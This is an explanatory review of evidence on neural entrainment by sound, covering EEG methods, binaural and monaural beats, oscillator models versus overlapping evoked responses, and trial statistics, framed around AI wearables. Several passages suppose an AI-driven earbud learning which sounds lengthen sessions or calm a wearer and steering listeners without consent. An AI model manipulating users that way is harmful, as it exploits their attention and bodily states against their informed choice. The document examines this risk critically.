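# Neural entrainment by sound: how strong the evidence is and what it means for the safety of AI devices

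## Brain rhythms, beats and the four claims to be tested

Neural entrainment is a shift in the timing of an ongoing electrical rhythm in the brain to match an outside rhythm. In entrainment by sound, the outside rhythm would be a steady pulse that the listener hears. Neuroscientists study the idea, and companies sell apps, audio tracks and lately earbuds with the promise that sound at the right rate will calm a listener, sharpen attention or deepen sleep. Marketing tends to call any brain response to a beat "brainwave entrainment", and this loose usage has spread. HDIAC's *Brainwave Entrainment Using Low Audio Frequency Stimulation* (2023), a literature search by a US defence information centre, defines the term as the brain's electrical response to rhythmic stimulation. By that definition entrainment is close to guaranteed, because the brain responds to practically every sound a person hears.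 It is much harder to show that the sound has shifted the timing of a rhythm the brain already had, and harder still to show that the listener feels or performs differently as a result.

### What an EEG records

Most of the evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of small voltages at the scalp. When a neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, receives input from other neurons, a tiny current flows through it. One such current is too weak to reach the scalp, so an electrode picks up the combined signal of a very large number of cells acting together. Freedman's *Electroencephalography*, a chapter of the MSD Manual for doctors, describes a standard set of 20 electrodes and normal waking waves of about 50 millionths of a volt. EEG tracks brain activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* gives its spatial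 resolution as 10 to 20 millimetres.

The trace looks like an irregular wave. Researchers split it mathematically into component frequencies, measured in cycles per second or hertz (Hz), and report the strength of the signal at each one, called power. By convention they group the frequencies into bands with Greek names. *Normal EEG Waveforms*, a StatPearls reference text for clinicians, is the source for the ranges, typical settings and exceptions below.

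| Band | Frequency | Typical setting | Also appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5–4 Hz | deep sleep | waking patients with widespread brain dysfunction |
| Theta | 4–7 Hz | drowsiness, light sleep | strong emotion, mental effort |
| Alpha | 8–12 Hz | relaxed wakefulness with eyes closed | some comas |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | ordinary wakefulness | drowsiness, people on sedatives |
| Gamma | 30–80 Hz | perception, attention, working memory | several stages of sleep |

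The commercial promise rests on the third column. The reasoning is that if alpha goes with relaxation, a 10 Hz pulse should relax people. *Study protocol to support the development of an all-night binaural beat frequency*, a plan for a sleep-audio programme, claims that each band produces its own level of consciousness, so "one only has to adjust the sound frequencies to each ear" to obtain the desired one. *Replicating Cortical Signatures May Open the Possibility for “Transplanting” Brain States* more cautiously hypothesizes that if a brain state produces a certain pattern of waves, reproducing that pattern should bring back the state, at least in the same person.

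The fourth column shows the problem with the simple version. Most sedatives increase beta, the rhythm supposedly linked to alertness. Delta, the rhythm of deep sleep, is an even clearer exception. *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity* (Frohlich, Bird and colleagues, 2020) describes children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, who show strong delta waves while fully awake and acting on purpose. Drugs can do something similar in healthy adults. *Paradoxical pharmacological dissociations result from drugs that enhance delta oscillations* (Frohlich, Mediano and colleagues, 2023), a review of such drugs, includes a reanalysis of recordings from 14 volunteers who had taken the epilepsy drug tiagabine. Their average power at 3.3 Hz rose to more than five times its level on placebo. Tiagabine sedates people and confuses some of them,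 but the volunteers did not lose consciousness. Strong delta is therefore not enough to put a person to sleep.

These cases leave open whether altering a rhythm ever has any effect. To find out, an experimenter has to produce the rhythm and then measure behaviour, as Thut, Veniero and colleagues (2011) point out in *Rhythmic TMS Causes Local Entrainment of Natural Oscillatory Signatures*. They drove brain rhythms with magnetic pulses through the skull. Other laboratories switch genetically altered neurons on and off with light, and Ibarra-Lecue, Haegens and Harris (2022) argue in *Breaking Down a Rhythm* that such methods have moved the field from correlation towards causes. So the hypothesis that rhythms have some causal role in the brain is credible. It offers limited support for claims about audio tracks, though, because a magnetic coil or a light source acts on the cortex directly, while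 sound has to reach it through the ear and several relay stations.

### How two tones make a beat

People cannot hear a 10 Hz tone, since hearing starts at roughly 20 Hz. To deliver a 10 Hz rhythm through sound, an audible sound has to pulse ten times a second. The simplest way to do this is amplitude modulation, a regular rise and fall in loudness. Playing two steady tones 10 Hz apart can also produce the pulsing.

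Take tones of 400 Hz and 410 Hz. Add them together and the sum is

sin(2π·400t) + sin(2π·410t) = 2 · cos(2π·5t) · sin(2π·405t).

The last factor is a tone at 405 Hz, which sets the pitch. The cosine in front makes the tone grow louder and softer. It completes five cycles a second, but loudness peaks at both its highest and its lowest point. The listener therefore hears ten pulses a second, which equals the difference between the two tones' frequencies. This pulsing is called a monaural beat, and it is present in the sound itself, so a microphone would record it.

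For a binaural beat, the same two tones go to separate ears, with 400 Hz in the left and 410 Hz in the right. Neither ear receives a pulsing sound, but the two waves drift in and out of step ten times a second. The brain is sensitive to that drift because it uses tiny timing differences between the ears to work out where a sound comes from. In *Auditory Beat Stimulation and its Effects on Cognition and Mood States*, Chaieb, Wilpert and colleagues (2015) locate the effect in the superior olivary nuclei, a relay in the brainstem, where neurons fire at a rate that follows the changing difference. The listener hears a 10 Hz pulse that seems to come from inside the head.

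People hear binaural beats only within narrow limits. According to *Binaural beats to entrain the brain?* (Ingendoh, Posny and Heine, 2023), both tones must be below about 1,000 Hz, because the auditory pathway cannot follow faster waves, and the effect is clearest near 400 Hz. The tones must also differ by no more than about 30 Hz, or people hear two separate tones. When the difference is below 3 Hz, the sound seems to rotate from ear to ear. From 3 to about 20 Hz it throbs, and above that it sounds rough. The 30 Hz limit varies with the technique and describes what people hear. Laboratories do use 40 Hz binaural beats, and some have recorded a brain response to them.

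Binaural beats require headphones, because over loudspeakers the tones mix in the air and the listener gets a monaural beat instead. *An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch* uses this to check equipment. Two tones near 1,800 Hz, too high for the binaural illusion, will beat audibly only if the left and right channels are leaking into each other. A product that depends on binaural beats works only with both ears covered and the channels kept separate, while one that modulates loudness can use a single earbud or a speaker across the room.

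### From Dove to commercial audio

The Prussian physicist Heinrich Wilhelm Dove described binaural beats in 1839. According to Ingendoh and colleagues, scientists regarded them for more than a century as a curiosity with no counterpart in nature. Monaural beats had a longer history outside the laboratory, for instance in the singing bowls of Tibetan monks. Scientists' view of binaural beats changed in October 1973, when Gerald Oster gathered the scattered findings in a Scientific American article, *Auditory Beats in the Brain*. He also suggested practical uses for the effect, and the idea spread well beyond science.

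Research lagged behind the enthusiasm. A quarter of a century later, the abstract of *Binaural auditory beats affect vigilance performance and mood* (1998) still described the link to altered consciousness as anecdotal, with few published scientific studies. Companies sold binaural audio anyway. I-Doser, probably the best-known brand, offered packs that promised to change the listener's state of mind. Basic research on how the brain handles the beats picked up only in the 2000s, by which time sellers had already settled on the labels "alpha" for calm and "beta" for focus.

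### Four claims

Much of the confusion in this field comes from sliding between four statements that need different evidence.

- The response claim: a rhythmic sound produces a measurable signal in the brain.
- The entrainment claim: that signal is an ongoing brain rhythm shifting its timing to match the sound, as opposed to a string of evoked responses, the brief electrical reactions that each separate pulse would set off in any case.
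- The effect claim: the sound changes how people feel, attend, remember or sleep.
- The exploitation claim: a device could use such changes to steer a listener, with or without the listener's consent.

In *Binaural Beats through the Auditory Pathway* (Orozco Perez, Dumas and Lehmann, 2020), sixteen volunteers listened to binaural and monaural beats, eight minutes at a time, while the researchers recorded their EEG and asked them to rate how relaxed and absorbed they felt. Both sounds produced a brain signal at the frequency of the tones and another at the rate of the beat. Neither changed the ratings. These results support the response claim but, in this small sample, not the effect claim. Orozco Perez and colleagues call the signal at the beat rate entrainment, but a series of evoked responses would also produce a scalp signal at that frequency, so the entrainment claim needs further tests.

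Ingendoh and colleagues complain that most studies of mood and cognition assume entrainment without measuring it. These studies then treat an improvement in mood as evidence of entrainment, when the cause might have been half an hour of rest, pleasant music or the expectation of feeling better.

The exploitation claim does not depend on the entrainment claim. Suppose a learning system plays a listener many sounds, records which ones are followed by a slower heart rate or a longer session, and plays more of those. It will find the sounds that work on that person, without needing a theory of brain rhythms. AI-optimised audio is sound that a learning system selects or generates in this way to raise some measured outcome.

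Wearable AI devices are earbuds, glasses, pendants or headbands that play sound and run or connect to an AI model. People wear them for hours, often alone and sometimes asleep. Some now carry brain sensors. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes the Neurable One, headphones with 12 EEG sensors that give the wearer live feedback on focus and fatigue. NextSense, a Californian company, makes earbuds that use six EEG sensors to time sounds during sleep. This is closed-loop stimulation, in which a live measurement of the listener sets the timing of the sound. The company advertises that the earbuds learn the wearer's individual patterns over time. Athletech News reports that "relax" and "focus" modes are in development, with audio that adjusts live to brain signals. Earbuds without brain sensors can also adjust sound to the listener, though more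 crudely, using skipped tracks, volume changes or what the wearer says aloud.

### What a trial needs to show

A trial of the effect claim compares people who heard the sound with people who did not. Researchers express the difference as an effect size, usually d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores. A similar measure, g, includes a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At d = 0.5, the average person in the treated group does better than about 69% of the comparison group, and at d = 0.2, better than about 58%.

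In *Beating stress*, a trial led from Universal Music Group, Venkatesan, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) had people listen for 30 minutes to music with monaural beats in it, to the beats alone, or to a steady tone. Anxiety scores in the music group fell from 33.5 to 27.7 (d = 0.58), but this compares the group with itself before listening, so some of the drop could come from sitting quietly. Anxiety in the steady-tone group rose by about three points, perhaps because half an hour of one unchanging note is unpleasant, so measuring against that group would make the music's effect look larger. No group heard the music without the beats, and Venkatesan and colleagues accept that their results do not show that the beats added to the effect.

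A good comparison is a sham control, a treatment that looks or sounds real but lacks the supposed active ingredient. The right sham depends on the claim. Monaural beats at the same rate work very well for testing whether the binaural illusion has an effect of its own. But if any steady rhythm relaxes people, both groups will relax equally and the comparison will miss the effect, so a test of rhythm itself needs a sound without the pulse. Silence is the weakest choice, because people in that group know they received no treatment.

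Blinding keeps that knowledge from influencing the results. In a single-blind trial, the participants do not know which treatment is meant to work. In a double-blind trial, the researchers who deal with them or score the results do not know either. Blinding is difficult with sound because anyone who has read about binaural beats may recognise the throb. Venkatesan and colleagues sensibly told participants nothing about the conditions, but the researchers knew who had heard what when they analysed the data.

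Then there is the number of people. With n people in each group, chance alone makes the measured d wobble with a standard error of about √(2/n). For a result to count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level, it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a trial to clear that bar 80% of the time, the conventional target for its power, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. So d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which rearranges to

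n per group ≈ 15.7 / d².

| True effect (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

Detecting an effect half the size requires four times as many people. Higher power also requires more people. Venkatesan and colleagues planned for 95% power at d = 0.49 and calculated that they needed 91 people per group. That matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The usual two-sided test would need about 109 per group.

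Designs in which each person hears every sound need fewer people, because everyone serves as their own comparison. Even so, with 16 listeners, as in the experiment by Orozco Perez and colleagues, a simple two-way comparison has 80% power only for differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Their finding of no change in mood rules out a dramatic effect but leaves a modest one possible. To conclude that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test to show that it is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

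Small trials also distort the published evidence when journals and authors prefer positive results, a tendency known as publication bias. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.6 to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant trial of that size in the expected direction will overstate it at least threefold, and if the other trials go unpublished, the average of the published ones will be far too high.

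A university laboratory can rarely recruit the 393 people per group needed to detect an effect of 0.2, but a company with a popular product can try two versions of a sound on 40,000 users each, detect an effect of 0.02 and keep whichever version has the larger effect. No listener would notice an effect that small on any one day. Single-session trials cannot show whether many such effects, chosen one after another by an optimising system, would add up to something a person would notice.

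## What entrainment would mean, and how it differs from an echo of the sound

The entrainment claim is about an oscillator, a word physicists use more strictly than most people who write about brain waves. A self-sustained oscillator, such as a beating heart, keeps its own rhythm going and returns to that rhythm after a disturbance. *Quantum synchronization* (Lahiri and Gupta, 2026), a tutorial that begins with everyday oscillators, explains the mechanism with an equation that Balthasar van der Pol wrote for early electronic circuits. The system gains energy when its swing is small and loses energy when its swing is large, so the strength of the rhythm settles at one value. Its timing has no preferred value, so an oscillator pushed slightly ahead in its cycle stays ahead. A weak outside rhythm can therefore shift an oscillator's timing while barely changing its strength.

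### When a rhythm locks and when it drifts

Let p be the phase difference, meaning how far the oscillator lags behind the outside rhythm, measured as an angle in which a full cycle is 2π radians. The Adler equation describes how that lag changes:

dp/dt = D − K sin p

D is the frequency mismatch between the two rhythms, and K is the coupling, or how strongly the outside rhythm can correct the oscillator's timing. The mismatch makes the lag grow and the coupling pulls it back, most strongly when the lag is a quarter of a cycle. The two rhythms lock only if D is no larger than K, because only then is there a lag at which the two effects balance. *Synchronization of organ pipes* applies the same equation to organ pipes.

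Suppose a listener has a brain rhythm of 10 Hz and hears a sound pulsing at 11 Hz. The mismatch D is one cycle, or 6.28 radians, per second. If K is 8, the balance point is where sin p = 6.28/8 = 0.785, a lag of about 52 degrees. The brain rhythm then runs at exactly 11 Hz, about 13 milliseconds behind the sound. After a small disturbance it returns to that lag, and most of the error is gone in a fifth of a second.

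If K is 5, sin p would have to be 1.26, which is impossible, so the lag keeps growing. Its average growth rate is √(D² − K²), here 3.8 radians per second, according to *Quantum limit cycles and synchronization from a measurement perspective* (2025). The brain rhythm speeds up from 10 Hz to about 10.4 Hz and falls a full cycle behind the sound every 1.65 seconds. The lag changes slowly near a quarter cycle and faster elsewhere, so a recording would show some phases more often than others. On a scale from 0 (every phase equally common) to 1 (always the same phase), this unlocked rhythm would score about 0.5, so a moderate phase preference is poor evidence of locking.

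These values of K are invented, and real ones would depend on the listener and the sound, but the arithmetic limits what a seller can plausibly promise. With K = 8, the 10 Hz rhythm locks to pulses between about 8.7 and 11.3 Hz. Slowing it to 6 Hz, in the theta band, would take a K above 25. The equation may fail with coupling that strong, since it assumes that the coupling is weak compared with the processes that keep the oscillator's amplitude steady.

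Entrainment also differs from resonance, in which an outside rhythm makes an oscillator swing more strongly at its natural frequency. Keitel, Keitel and colleagues (2025), in *Brain rhythms in cognition*, note that researchers sometimes use the two words as synonyms and that resonance can turn into entrainment when the outside rhythm is strong enough.

### How separate responses add up to a rhythm

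A rhythmic brain response to sound can also be explained without an oscillator. If clicks come fast enough, the evoked response to one is still under way when the next begins. The overlapping responses add together, and their sum is regular because the clicks are. *Sustained neural rhythms reveal endogenous oscillations supporting speech perception* traces this idea to Walter and Walter, who in 1949 distinguished true driving of a brain rhythm from a "fusion of evoked responses giving an accidental appearance of rhythmicity".

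Separate responses to clicks can add up to a steady rhythm. In a simplified example at 40 Hz, where clicks come 25 milliseconds apart, each click evokes a wave that peaks 5, 30 and 55 milliseconds later, at heights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, with dips of 0.8 and 0.5 midway between the peaks. If clicks come at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, then at 55 milliseconds the last peak from the first click, the middle peak from the second and the first peak from the third coincide and add up to 2.1. Half a click interval later, two dips coincide and add up to −1.3. If the clicks continue, the peaks line up again every 25 milliseconds. The recording shows a clean 40 Hz wave with a swing of 3.4, nearly twice the swing of a single response, even though nothing in the brain in this example oscillates at 40 Hz on its own.

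With clicks 37.5 milliseconds apart, peaks in the response to one click fall on dips in the response to another, and the swing shrinks to 1.1. A researcher who tried several rates and found the largest response at 40 Hz might conclude that the brain has a natural rhythm at that rate. *Simulation on the Comparison of Steady-State Responses Synthesized by Transient Templates* describes the general rule that overlap strengthens or weakens the response depending on the repetition rate.

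Real responses to clicks have roughly the required shape. In *Improved Transient Response Estimations in Predicting 40 Hz Auditory Steady-State Response*, Tan, Fu and colleagues (2017) note that a major peak follows the brainstem's early response by about 25 milliseconds. In 19 listeners, they tested whether adding together the responses to single clicks would reproduce the auditory steady-state response (ASSR), the scalp signal at the repetition rate of a steadily pulsing sound. Responses to slow clicks, about five a second, predicted it badly, with significant errors at 46% of time points. When they instead estimated the single response from steady click trains at eight fast rates, significant errors fell to 11% of time points, and an overall test found no significant difference between the predicted and recorded signals.

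That is good evidence for overlap, but it has two weaknesses. With only nineteen people, a non-significant difference does not show that two signals are the same. And Tan and colleagues took their best estimate from fast, steady trains, so it could already include anything that steady stimulation does to the brain, including entrainment. They also describe results that simple addition explains poorly. For example, Ross and colleagues played a brief noise during a steady 40 Hz sound, and the noise disturbed the steady response for longer than the response evoked by the noise could explain. Such a result rules out simple addition but does not establish an oscillator, because the responses would also fail to add up if neurons responded less after recent activity.

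### What would tell them apart

Both accounts predict a peak in the EEG at the rate of the sound. They part ways elsewhere.

| Observation | Entrained oscillator | Overlapping responses |
|---|---|---|
| The sound stops | The rhythm continues for some cycles | The rhythm ends when the last response fades |
| The sound's rate moves away from the listener's own rhythm | Locking fails beyond a limit | A response follows at any rate, larger or smaller depending on overlap |
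| The sound speeds up | The phase difference stays nearly constant if coupling is strong | The delay in milliseconds stays constant, so the phase difference grows |
| Identical pulses arrive at a steady rate | The brain may respond once for every two pulses | The response repeats with every pulse |

The test that has attracted the most attention is whether the effect continues after the sound stops. In *Forward entrainment*, Saberi and Hickok (2022) use the title term for any part of the effect that outlasts the stimulus. In 2015 they and a colleague had five people listen to noise that swelled and faded three times a second for three seconds, then stayed level for one more. A faint tone sometimes sounded in the level part, and listeners detected it better at some moments than at others, as though the 3 Hz rhythm were still running. Sun and colleagues later did not find the pattern in their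 group as a whole and saw it in only about a third of listeners.

Henry, Obleser and colleagues (2025), in *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, confirmed that the effect exists. They published their methods and analysis plan in advance, and 25 teams in ten countries tested 149 listeners on 2,250 trials each. Detection rose and fell at 3 Hz after the pulsing ended, with similar timing across listeners. The size of the effect varied so much that the teams with the strongest and weakest results would have reached opposite conclusions if they had worked alone. Neither age nor musical background predicted who showed the effect, though it was somewhat stronger in more motivated listeners.

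The cause of the rhythm is less certain. The nine target times covered only two cycles, about two-thirds of a second, and a slow evoked response can last that long. Listeners who have heard nine swells may also expect a tenth and time their attention to it. Henry and colleagues leave open whether the rhythm arises in the auditory cortex or in attention. They think earlier attempts may have failed because all the tones were equally hard to hear. If the rhythm appears only when difficulty varies, that suggests attention plays a part.

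*Sustained neural rhythms reveal endogenous oscillations supporting speech perception* reports that rhythmic brain responses outlasted rhythmic speech, and that a rhythm in perception outlasted electrical stimulation of the scalp. These results are among the best evidence that a real oscillator takes part. But a brain circuit that rings briefly at its natural frequency, as a struck bell does, would also produce an after-effect without being self-sustained, as the strict definition requires.

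Experimenters can also weaken the echo by using speech without the regular changes in loudness that would drive it. *The Role of High-Level Processes for Oscillatory Phase Entrainment to Speech Sound*, a 2015 review, describes two studies in which brain activity still aligned with speech that had no systematic changes in loudness or in its mix of frequencies. This alignment can't be an echo of the loudness, but it could still be a response to each syllable that a listener recognises. According to the review, most studies probably record a mixture of evoked and entrained activity.

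Researchers test phase by changing the speed of the sound. If the brain responds 100 milliseconds after each sound, the delay is 72 degrees of a cycle at 2 Hz and 180 degrees at 5 Hz. A strongly coupled oscillator would keep a similar phase difference at both speeds. Doelling and colleagues (2019) played piano music at six note rates and found that the phase was more stable than would be expected from evoked responses alone. They concluded that oscillators contributed.

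Damsma, de Roo and colleagues (2025), in *Tempo-dependent selective enhancement of neural responses at the beat frequency*, then ran a similar comparison with a woodblock pattern at five tempos. Twelve people tapped along at close to two beats a second, skipping beats as the music sped up, and on separate trials their EEG showed the same shift towards a rate near 2 Hz. This shift doesn't by itself show that the brain has its own preferred rhythm, because a model that only added up evoked responses reproduced it about as well as an oscillator model did. The slow shape of each evoked response favours slow rhythms. The two models differed more clearly in phase. On a scale where 1 means the same phase at every tempo, the oscillator model scored 0.80, the evoked model 0.23 and the listeners 0.41 on average.

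The listeners' score is closer to the evoked model but reliably above it, which fits a mixture of evoked responses and oscillation. The difference from the piano study may come from the sounds, since a woodblock starts abruptly and piano notes in a musical passage start more smoothly. A low score also does not rule out an oscillator, because under the Adler equation the phase of a weakly coupled oscillator relative to the sound shifts by as much as half a cycle between the edges of its locking range.

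The most direct prediction of the locking equation is that locking depends on the listener's own frequency, which is hard to check without knowing that frequency independently. *Sensory stimuli dominate over rhythmic electrical stimulation in modulating behavior* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate it for individual listeners, who had to detect short silent gaps in noise. The clearest results were that deeper pulsing made detection follow the sound more closely, and that the sound influenced detection more than a rhythmic current through the scalp did. Both an oscillator and an echo would respond more to deeper pulsing, so that result doesn't distinguish between them.

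*Dithering suppresses half-harmonic neural synchronisation to photic stimulation in humans*, a 2026 flicker study, reports a brain rhythm at half the flicker rate, which an echo explains less easily. If every flash evoked an identical response, the sum of those responses would repeat with every flash and could contain no rhythm at half the rate. The researchers could reproduce the rhythm with a model in which evoked responses alternate in size, but that model failed when they made the timing of the flashes slightly irregular. At the flicker rate itself, they could not distinguish entrainment from overlapping evoked responses. The study suggests that a rhythmic stimulus can probably entrain human brain activity, but it used light, so it does not show that sound does.

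### One word, two meanings

Some of the disagreement is about what "entrainment" means. In *Neural Entrainment and Attentional Selection in the Listening Brain* (2019), Obleser and Kayser distinguished a narrow sense, in which a self-sustained oscillator adjusts to the input, from a broad sense, which covers any alignment between brain activity and a stimulus. The broad sense lets researchers study how the brain follows speech without first establishing the mechanism. *Neural Tracking*, a 2022 editorial, takes the same practical view but uses the word "tracking" instead for the broad sense, because scalp recordings can rarely identify the mechanism.

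*Rhythmic facilitation of sensory processing* (Haegens and Zion Golumbic, 2018) listed as highly controversial both how entrained rhythms affect perception and whether entrainment is automatic or under a person's control. *The Involvement of Endogenous Neural Oscillations in the Processing of Rhythmic Input* (Zoefel, ten Oever and Sack, 2018) argued that entrained oscillations are involved in processing rhythmic input and help the brain predict what comes next, but also listed what remained to be proved. On the opposing side, *Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials Can Be Explained by Temporal Superposition* (2011) had already argued that the brain's steady response to repeated visual stimuli can be explained by overlapping responses to the individual stimuli. The dispute over whether 40 Hz light entrains native rhythms in mice concerns the same question.

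By 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Obleser, Zoefel and Doelling, who had argued for entrainment, co-wrote the 35-author paper by Keitel and colleagues, which describes evidence for sensory entrainment, direct or indirect, as sparse. Their earlier position gives that judgment weight. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the stricter standard to treatments in *Auditory neural entrainment*, arguing that an ASSR shows that the stimulus reached its target but does not by itself prove entrainment. Much consumer marketing promises entrainment in the narrow sense, a change in the listener's own alpha rhythm, but its evidence is a brain response at 10 Hz, which shows entrainment only in the broad sense.

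### Where the difference matters for safety

If sound acts by entrainment, a device would need to know the listener's own brain rhythm to work reliably. A fixed 10 Hz track would entrain some people's rhythms but not others', while earbuds that measured each wearer's rhythm could start at a rate close enough to entrain it and then shift it gradually. Brain sensors would then increase a device's power to influence the wearer, as well as the privacy risk. If sound instead acts through evoked responses, its effect would depend on loudness, sharp onsets and repetition rate, which any speaker can control without a sensor.

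Attention is another difference between entrainment and an evoked response. According to Damsma and colleagues, the studies that found a brain rhythm persisting after the sound ended had listeners attend to the sound for a task, and a study of passive listening found no such persistence at slow rates. In their own experiment, EEG responses during the sound were much the same whether people listened to it or watched a silent film. Someone who wears earbuds while working is closer to the film condition, so it is safer to assume that background audio produces evoked responses rather than entrainment.

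Neither account predicts that a change in brain rhythm will outlast the sound by long. Henry and colleagues tracked detection for under a second after the pulsing ended. If a listener still feels calmer or foggier an hour after taking the earbuds out, the cause is more likely something slower, such as sleepiness, a change of mood or a habit.

An evoked rhythm could still affect the listener while it lasts. Damsma and colleagues suggest that evoked responses may themselves make the cortex alternately more and less excitable, and so steer attention towards certain moments. Proving that a device's audio causes no entrainment would therefore not show that the audio is harmless.

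## What brain recordings show

A steady rhythm reliably produces two kinds of signal in a brain recording, and both support the response claim. The frequency-following response (FFR) copies the sound wave itself, so a 400 Hz tone produces a 400 Hz signal. The auditory steady-state response (ASSR) follows the rate at which the sound pulses.

### Finding a signal below the background

Both signals are much weaker than the brain's ongoing activity. Engelbregt, Barmentlo and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of binaural and monaural beat stimulation on attention and EEG*, report power in absolute units, which allows a rough estimate of the ASSR's strength. At a midline electrode at the front of the scalp, average 40 Hz power was 0.183 squared microvolts (a microvolt is a millionth of a volt) while listeners heard pink noise, a steady hiss, and 0.232 while they heard a 40 Hz monaural beat. If the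 beat caused the whole difference, the response had a strength of about √0.049, or 0.2 microvolts. The background at 40 Hz was about twice as strong, at 0.4 microvolts, and normal waking waves reach about 50 microvolts.

Researchers recover such a signal by averaging many repetitions of it. Orozco Perez and colleagues put 64 electrodes on each listener's scalp, sampled the voltage 2,048 times a second while a beat played for eight minutes, and cut the recording into sixty stretches of eight seconds. Each stretch holds a whole number of cycles of the beat (56 at 7 Hz, 320 at 40 Hz), so the response lines up across stretches. The brain's ongoing activity has no fixed timing relative to the sound, so averaging the sixty stretches shrinks it by a factor of √60, or nearly eight, while leaving the response at full size. The researchers then compared the averaged wave's power at the beat frequency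 with the power at the same frequency during eight minutes of silence.

One recording yields both the frequency-following response (FFR) and the auditory steady-state response (ASSR). For the FFR, the researchers kept only frequencies above 100 Hz and measured the power at the frequencies of the tones. For the ASSR, they kept frequencies from 1 to 100 Hz, removed signals from the eyes and muscles, and measured the power at 7 and 40 Hz.

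The FFR needs an extra precaution because the electrical signal that drives an earphone has the same frequency as the tone, and an electrode on the scalp can pick it up directly. The sensory cells of the inner ear also produce a voltage that copies the sound. Researchers usually invert the sound wave on every other presentation and combine the two sets of recordings, which helps to separate these artefacts from the brain's response. Orozco Perez and colleagues did not do this and relied on shielded earphones, a limitation they acknowledge. Engelbregt and colleagues piped the sound through stethoscope tubes to keep the headphones away from the electrodes. The ASSR to a binaural beat is less exposed to this problem because neither earphone carries a 40 Hz signal, so a 40 Hz peak in the recording almost certainly comes from the listener.

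### Where the signals arise, and why 40 Hz stands out

Sound reaches the cortex through a chain of relays. Chaieb and colleagues trace it from the inner ear to the cochlear nucleus in the brainstem and on to the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, with some fibres passing through the superior olivary complex, which combines signals from the two ears. Neurons in the lower relays can fire in step with waves that repeat several hundred times a second, but cortical neurons mostly cannot, so the FFR to a tone near 400 Hz very probably comes from the brainstem.

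Monaural and binaural beats enter this chain at different points. *Binaural Beat* (López-Caballero and Escera, 2017) reports, from earlier work, that neurons in the cochlear nucleus already follow a monaural beat. A binaural beat first appears in the superior olivary complex, and animal recordings show neurons in the inferior colliculus firing in step with it.

The 40 Hz ASSR recorded at the scalp comes largely from the auditory cortex. Orozco Perez and colleagues describe a study by Becher and others, who recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of neurological patients. A 40 Hz monaural beat raised 40 Hz power on the outer side of the temporal lobe, where the auditory cortex lies, but activity deeper in the same lobe became less synchronised. *Effects of 40 Hz Brain Stimulation Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, says that the response also reaches the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus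 through connections within the cortex. It is unclear how far the response spreads, but the intracranial result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole brain synchronises to the beat.

The response near 40 Hz may be strong because successive evoked responses overlap, because a circuit in the cortex favours this rate, or both. In this circuit, excitatory cells activate a class of fast inhibitory cells, which briefly silence the excitatory cells. When the inhibition wears off, the excitatory cells fire again, and a full loop takes roughly 25 milliseconds. The 2026 review attributes the 40 Hz ASSR to these circuits, which also generate the brain's own gamma rhythm. If that is correct, the sound is driving circuits that can oscillate, but this does not show that the sound has shifted the timing of an oscillation already under way.

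The strength of the ASSR also depends on how alert the listener is, which matters for its best-established practical use, testing babies' hearing. Ingendoh and colleagues note that clinicians use modulated tones in diagnosis. A baby cannot press a button on hearing a tone, but an EEG component at exactly the tone's pulse rate shows that the sound has reached the brain. The audiologist lowers the volume until that component disappears to estimate the quietest sound the baby can hear. Because sleep weakens the 40 Hz response, tests on sleeping infants generally use pulse rates of about 80 Hz or more. The test works because the response requires no cooperation, attention or particular mood, which is also why detecting it in an adult wearing headphones reveals little about that person's state of mind.

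### Two meanings of "frequency-following response"

Auditory scientists use "frequency-following response" (FFR) to mean brain activity that follows a tone's own frequency. Promoters of binaural beats often use the term to mean a shift of the brain's dominant rhythm to the rate of the beat. With tones of 400 and 410 Hz, the scientists' FFR is a pair of faint signals at those frequencies, mostly from the brainstem, while the promoters' FFR would be a 10 Hz rhythm across the cortex.

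A single paper can use both meanings. *Effect of Binaural Beats on Affective Symptoms and Performance*, a 2025 paper, first describes the FFR as brain activity that comes to match the stimulus frequency through entrainment. In the next sentence, it describes the FFR as an evoked response that provides information on sound processing. A reader could easily mistake evidence of an evoked response for evidence of entrainment.

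The mix-up matters because the frequency-following response (FFR), in the scientists' sense, is very easy to obtain. Orozco Perez and colleagues found it with both binaural and monaural beats and detected no difference in its size. It reflects the two tones, and a listener would produce it even without a beat. The claim that binaural beats produce an FFR can therefore be true but have no bearing on alpha or theta rhythms.

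Companies can similarly overstate what the ASSR shows. Brain.fm, which sells music with built-in pulsing, writes that ASSR studies consistently show the brain "reliably entrains" to rhythmic sound, particularly near 40 Hz and in the theta range. Its claim that pulses present in the sound produce more consistent responses than binaural beats is well supported. But the ASSR studies show entrainment only in the broad sense.

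### Fourteen studies of binaural beats

Ingendoh and colleagues searched three databases for EEG studies that tested whether binaural beats entrain the brain. They required healthy adults, a control condition and passive listening, with no second task. Seventeen studies qualified, and the reviewers dropped three because their EEG methods were outdated or poorly reported. Of the remaining fourteen, which had 4 to 47 participants each, five supported entrainment, eight contradicted it and one had mixed results. No study found entrainment in the beta band, which sellers associate with focus. Even so, *Effect of Inaudible Binaural Beats Stimulation Timing and Task Performance Level*, published in 2026, describes entrainment by binaural beats as consistently observed.

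The studies got different results partly because they measured different things. Some looked for an ASSR, a narrow peak at the beat rate, while most measured total power across a band such as theta. They also differed in beat rate, in length (from one minute to thirty) and in what the listeners did, which ranged from concentrating on the beat to watching a silent film. The method of analysis also affected the results. The mixed study found a change in theta's share of total power but not in theta power itself. When another team reanalysed its data with a different method, the result favoured entrainment.

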